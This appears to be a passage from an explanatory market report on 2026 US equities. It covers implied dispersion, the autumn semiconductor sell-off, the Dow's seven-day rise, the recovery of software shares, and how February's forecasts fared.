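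Implied dispersion also reached a record in July. It measures how differently investors expect individual shares to perform, and can be worked out from the prices of options, which are contracts whose value depends on how far a share or an index moves. Roughly:

Implied dispersion = √(average variance of the shares − variance of the index)

Variance is the square of the expected swing. Suppose options imply yearly swings of 40% for a typical share and 16% for the index. Dispersion is then √(1,600 − 256), or about 37%. If investors still expect 40% swings in individual shares but think most will move together, the implied swing for the index might rise to 30%, and dispersion would fall to √(1,600 − 900), or about 26%.

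A rotation should produce a high reading, and the BIS had seen a milder version of the same pattern over the winter. But many companies also report results in July, which makes options on single shares more expensive, and unrelated company news can move shares in different directions. The record is good evidence that investors were not expecting a general crash, but weaker evidence that they were moving money from one group to another.

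The chip boom continued after July, at least through September. The PHLX index was at most about 11,620 at the end of July and had recovered to 12,628.62 by the end of September.

| Date in 2026 | PHLX Semiconductor Index | Change since end of 2025 | Below the June record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 June | 14,634.72 | +107% | – |
| 30 September | 12,628.62 | +78% | 14% |
| 30 October | 10,688.80 | +51% | 27% |
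| 20 November | 8,408.59 | +19% | 43% |
| 4 December | 9,362.48 | +32% | 36% |

The closing levels come from EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026) and Ehsan's *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (2026) and *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

### The autumn sell-off

The chip index lost a quarter of its value in October and November. The last time it fell by more than 10% in two consecutive months was in 2008.

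The worst day was Thursday 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, when the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% and the PHLX index 12.25%. Investors worried that Democrats, who had won control of Congress, would slow the construction of data centres, according to Herbert (2026) in the Financial Times article *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي* ("Software companies' shares survive the AI decline"). The PHLX index fell another 10.73% on 20 November, and the Nasdaq-100 entered a bear market that month, meaning it was more than 20% below its peak.

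Chip shares had already lost 15% in October, so the election can't be the whole explanation. Rothschild & Co had blamed that autumn's nervousness about AI on financing, especially that of indebted "neocloud" companies, which buy AI chips and rent them out. Investors also doubted that AI would earn enough to pay for the data centres.

Chip makers' own results were excellent. Nvidia's revenue for the three months to 25 October was $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier, and the company expected about $130 billion in the following quarter. Its shares still fell 25% in November, their worst month since April 2022. Broadcom, another large maker of AI chips, lost less than 1%. Investors selling Nvidia were presumably worried about later years, as AppLovin's sellers had been in February. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also faced questions in Congress because some of the company's most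 advanced chips had ended up in China.

Software shares held up much better than chip shares. Herbert cites data from State Street, which holds shares for large institutions, showing that these investors had cut their chip holdings sharply in recent weeks and added to software. This is better evidence of a deliberate rotation than anything from February because it covers both selling and buying by the same class of investor, though it doesn't show that the same institutions did both.

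The autumn split is also easier to explain than February's, because investors who worried that customers would not pay enough for AI had a reason both to sell AI suppliers and to keep software makers.

### The Dow's seven-day rise

Shares outside technology fell far less than technology shares. From mid-October to 4 December, the Dow lost about 2% and the Russell 2000 less than 1%, while the S&P 500 lost about 6.5% and the Nasdaq-100 about 12%.

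The Dow then rose for seven trading days in a row, up to Wednesday 2 December, according to the German market report *Dow Jones steigt sieben Tage in Folge* (2026). The run began on 23 November, so it included 24 November, when the PHLX index dropped 7.88%.

For part of the run, investors were buying almost everything, and technology more than the rest, so the run was not entirely a move out of technology shares. On 27 November, the fourth of these days, the Nasdaq Composite gained 2.31% and the Dow 1.19%, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026). The Nasdaq-100 rebounded by 10% within a week.

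Only the last day, 2 December, resembled February, with the Dow gaining 0.63% to 51,257.32 while the Nasdaq-100 fell 0.57% and the S&P 500 barely moved. Börse Online said investors were switching to Dow shares because these had recovered less than technology shares. Amgen was the Dow's best performer. Software makers and companies spending on AI could still fall on the same day. Alphabet fell 2.8% after announcing a $17 billion data-centre campus in Georgia, and the software company MongoDB fell 19% even though analysts thought its quarter had been good.

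The pattern reversed the next day, when the Dow fell by 100 points and the PHLX index gained 3.9%. On Friday 4 December chip shares plunged again after The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and almost 20% below its target. Nvidia fell 7.8%, partly because it was late filing its quarterly report, and CoreWeave, a neocloud company, was down 12% in the afternoon.

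The S&P 500 lost 1.47% that day, but more of its shares rose than fell. Technology fell by more than 3.8%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). If the sector still made up about a third of the index, it accounted for about 1.3 percentage points of the loss, and the other ten sectors together fell only 0.3%. They held up despite an unexpectedly weak jobs report, which also lowered bond yields.

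### From 6 February to 4 December

By 4 December, the Dow had risen 1.3% from its first close above 50,000. The Nasdaq Composite had risen more, even after two months of heavy selling.

| Index | 6 February | 4 December | Change | Change since 30 January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow | 50,115.67 | 50,760.79 | +1.3% | +3.8% |
| S&P 500 | 6,932.30 | 7,297.07 | +5.3% | +5.2% |
| Nasdaq Composite | 23,031.21 | 24,186.78 | +5.0% | +3.1% |

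The last column shows how much the starting date matters. The Dow is ahead of the Nasdaq Composite by about 0.7 percentage points when measured from the Friday before the record week, but behind by 3.7 points when measured from the day of the record. A single week in February accounts for the difference, so neither index clearly won. These figures exclude dividends, which would help the Dow slightly.

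The S&P 500 did better than the Dow from either date. Neither index shows how the typical company did.

How chip shares performed in 2026 depends on the index. The PHLX index was up 32% for the year on 4 December, but in late November the S&P 500's semiconductor companies were slightly down for the year. The likely reason is that Nvidia dominates the S&P group because of its enormous market value, while the PHLX index limits the weight of its largest members. Nvidia closed at $152.55 on 30 November, 18% below its price on 6 February. Two popular chip funds also differ in how much Nvidia they hold, with about 17% of one and 6% of the other invested in the company.

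Software shares recovered from a much lower point. The S&P 500's software and services companies were down 18% for the year on 24 February, and in late November its software companies were only slightly down. Someone who bought such shares in late February and held them for nine months probably gained 15% to 20%, more than any index in the table.

### Buying software after the fall

Those who said in February that investors had overreacted to the threat to software were mostly right about prices. Robeco's *Software rethought* (2026) called the selling emotional and noted that most software companies were still reporting profits above forecasts. IGV had probably lost about a fifth of its value by the end of February, but on 12 October it closed at $111.31, up 5.3% for the year (Ehsan, *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April*, 2026). That implies a gain of about 30% for investors who bought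 it in February.

They first lost roughly another tenth of their money, though, as IGV fell to a low on 10 April that was about 30% below its price at the end of 2025. Shipp had expected software to recover against chips before the end of March, but chips pulled further ahead for almost three more months. The hedge funds that had made record bets against software by 24 February were making money until April, but they lost heavily if they kept those bets until October.

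The recovery doesn't prove that the fear of AI was mistaken. Ehsan argued that IGV's 41% gain between 13 April and 12 October came mostly from investors paying more for similar expected profits, since software profits rarely grow so fast. Such a gain can disappear after one season of weak forecasts. Customers may still cut the number of licences they pay for, but later than investors who sold the shares expected.

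Individual companies also fared very differently. Herbert reports that the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were up 72% and 89% for the year in late November, as investors expected AI to make hacking more common. Microsoft had recovered too. But Salesforce and Adobe were each down more than 30%, and Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, was down 58%. An investor who bought one well-known company instead of the whole group could easily have missed the recovery.

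In Morningstar's *What Top Investors Think of the US Software Apocalypse* (2026), two fund managers disagreed about software shares in the spring. Mark Schmehl of Fidelity said in March that the software sector in general was "just not worth investing in", because AI had made programming skill less scarce. Mark Casey, who manages a fund for American Funds, thought investors had been wrong to sell Salesforce, whose customers keep their records in its products and build their work around them. Schmehl soon turned out to be wrong about the sector, and by November Casey had not been proved right about Salesforce. Both managers, like Rothschild & Co, thought investors had failed to separate strong companies from weak ones, and the later gap between Palo Alto Networks and Intuit supports that view.

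### Other forecasts from February

Nasdaq's description of February as rotation rather than liquidation proved accurate. Ten months later the three main indexes were all above their levels of 6 February, despite a war, a bear market in chip shares and 10-year Treasury yields of about 5%. But the move away from technology did not last. Chip shares led the market in spring and fell in autumn, while software shares did roughly the opposite. Kristina Hooper, chief market strategist at the fund manager Man Group, told Herbert that the year had been a guessing game and that investors did not know who would win or lose from AI.

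Arya's team at Bank of America recommended chip makers on 3 February, and the bank's European strategists cut them to underweight on 20 February. Arya's advice was far better until June. By December, its success depended on what an investor had bought, because the broad PHLX index was well up for the year but Nvidia, one of the three shares that Arya's team had called cheap, was down. The strategists' argument that AI suppliers were too expensive looks better after the autumn, but investors who followed it from February missed an enormous rise.

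The bank's US strategists had expected an "AI air pocket" later in 2026. OpenAI's flat revenue and the fall in chip shares fit that forecast quite well. But spending on chips did not drop, and Nvidia was still forecasting growth. OpenAI's revenue rate of $50 billion was about two and a half times its rate at the start of the year, so demand for AI had grown a lot even though it had fallen short of the company's plans.

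Credit markets had given a useful warning in February about heavily indebted data-centre builders. On 4 December shares in Oracle, the most indebted of the hyperscalers, fell to their lowest in more than three years.

The expectation of interest rate cuts, one of the reasons given in February for the rise in Caterpillar and other cyclical shares, proved wrong. By December inflation was high, and traders saw about a 95% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise rates at its next meeting. Cyclical shares that rose anyway must have had other support, which in Caterpillar's case included data centres.

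Citrini Research's scenario runs to June 2028, so it is too early to judge all of it. It puts the S&P 500's peak in October 2026, and the index fell that autumn, but for a different reason. In the scenario AI works so well that office workers lose their jobs while Nvidia prospers, whereas investors in late 2026 were selling Nvidia because they doubted that AI would earn enough. US unemployment was 4% in November, the lowest since January 2025. James Knightley, an economist at ING Bank, cautioned that it had fallen mostly because people had left the workforce, and employers had cut 6,000 more jobs than they added that month.
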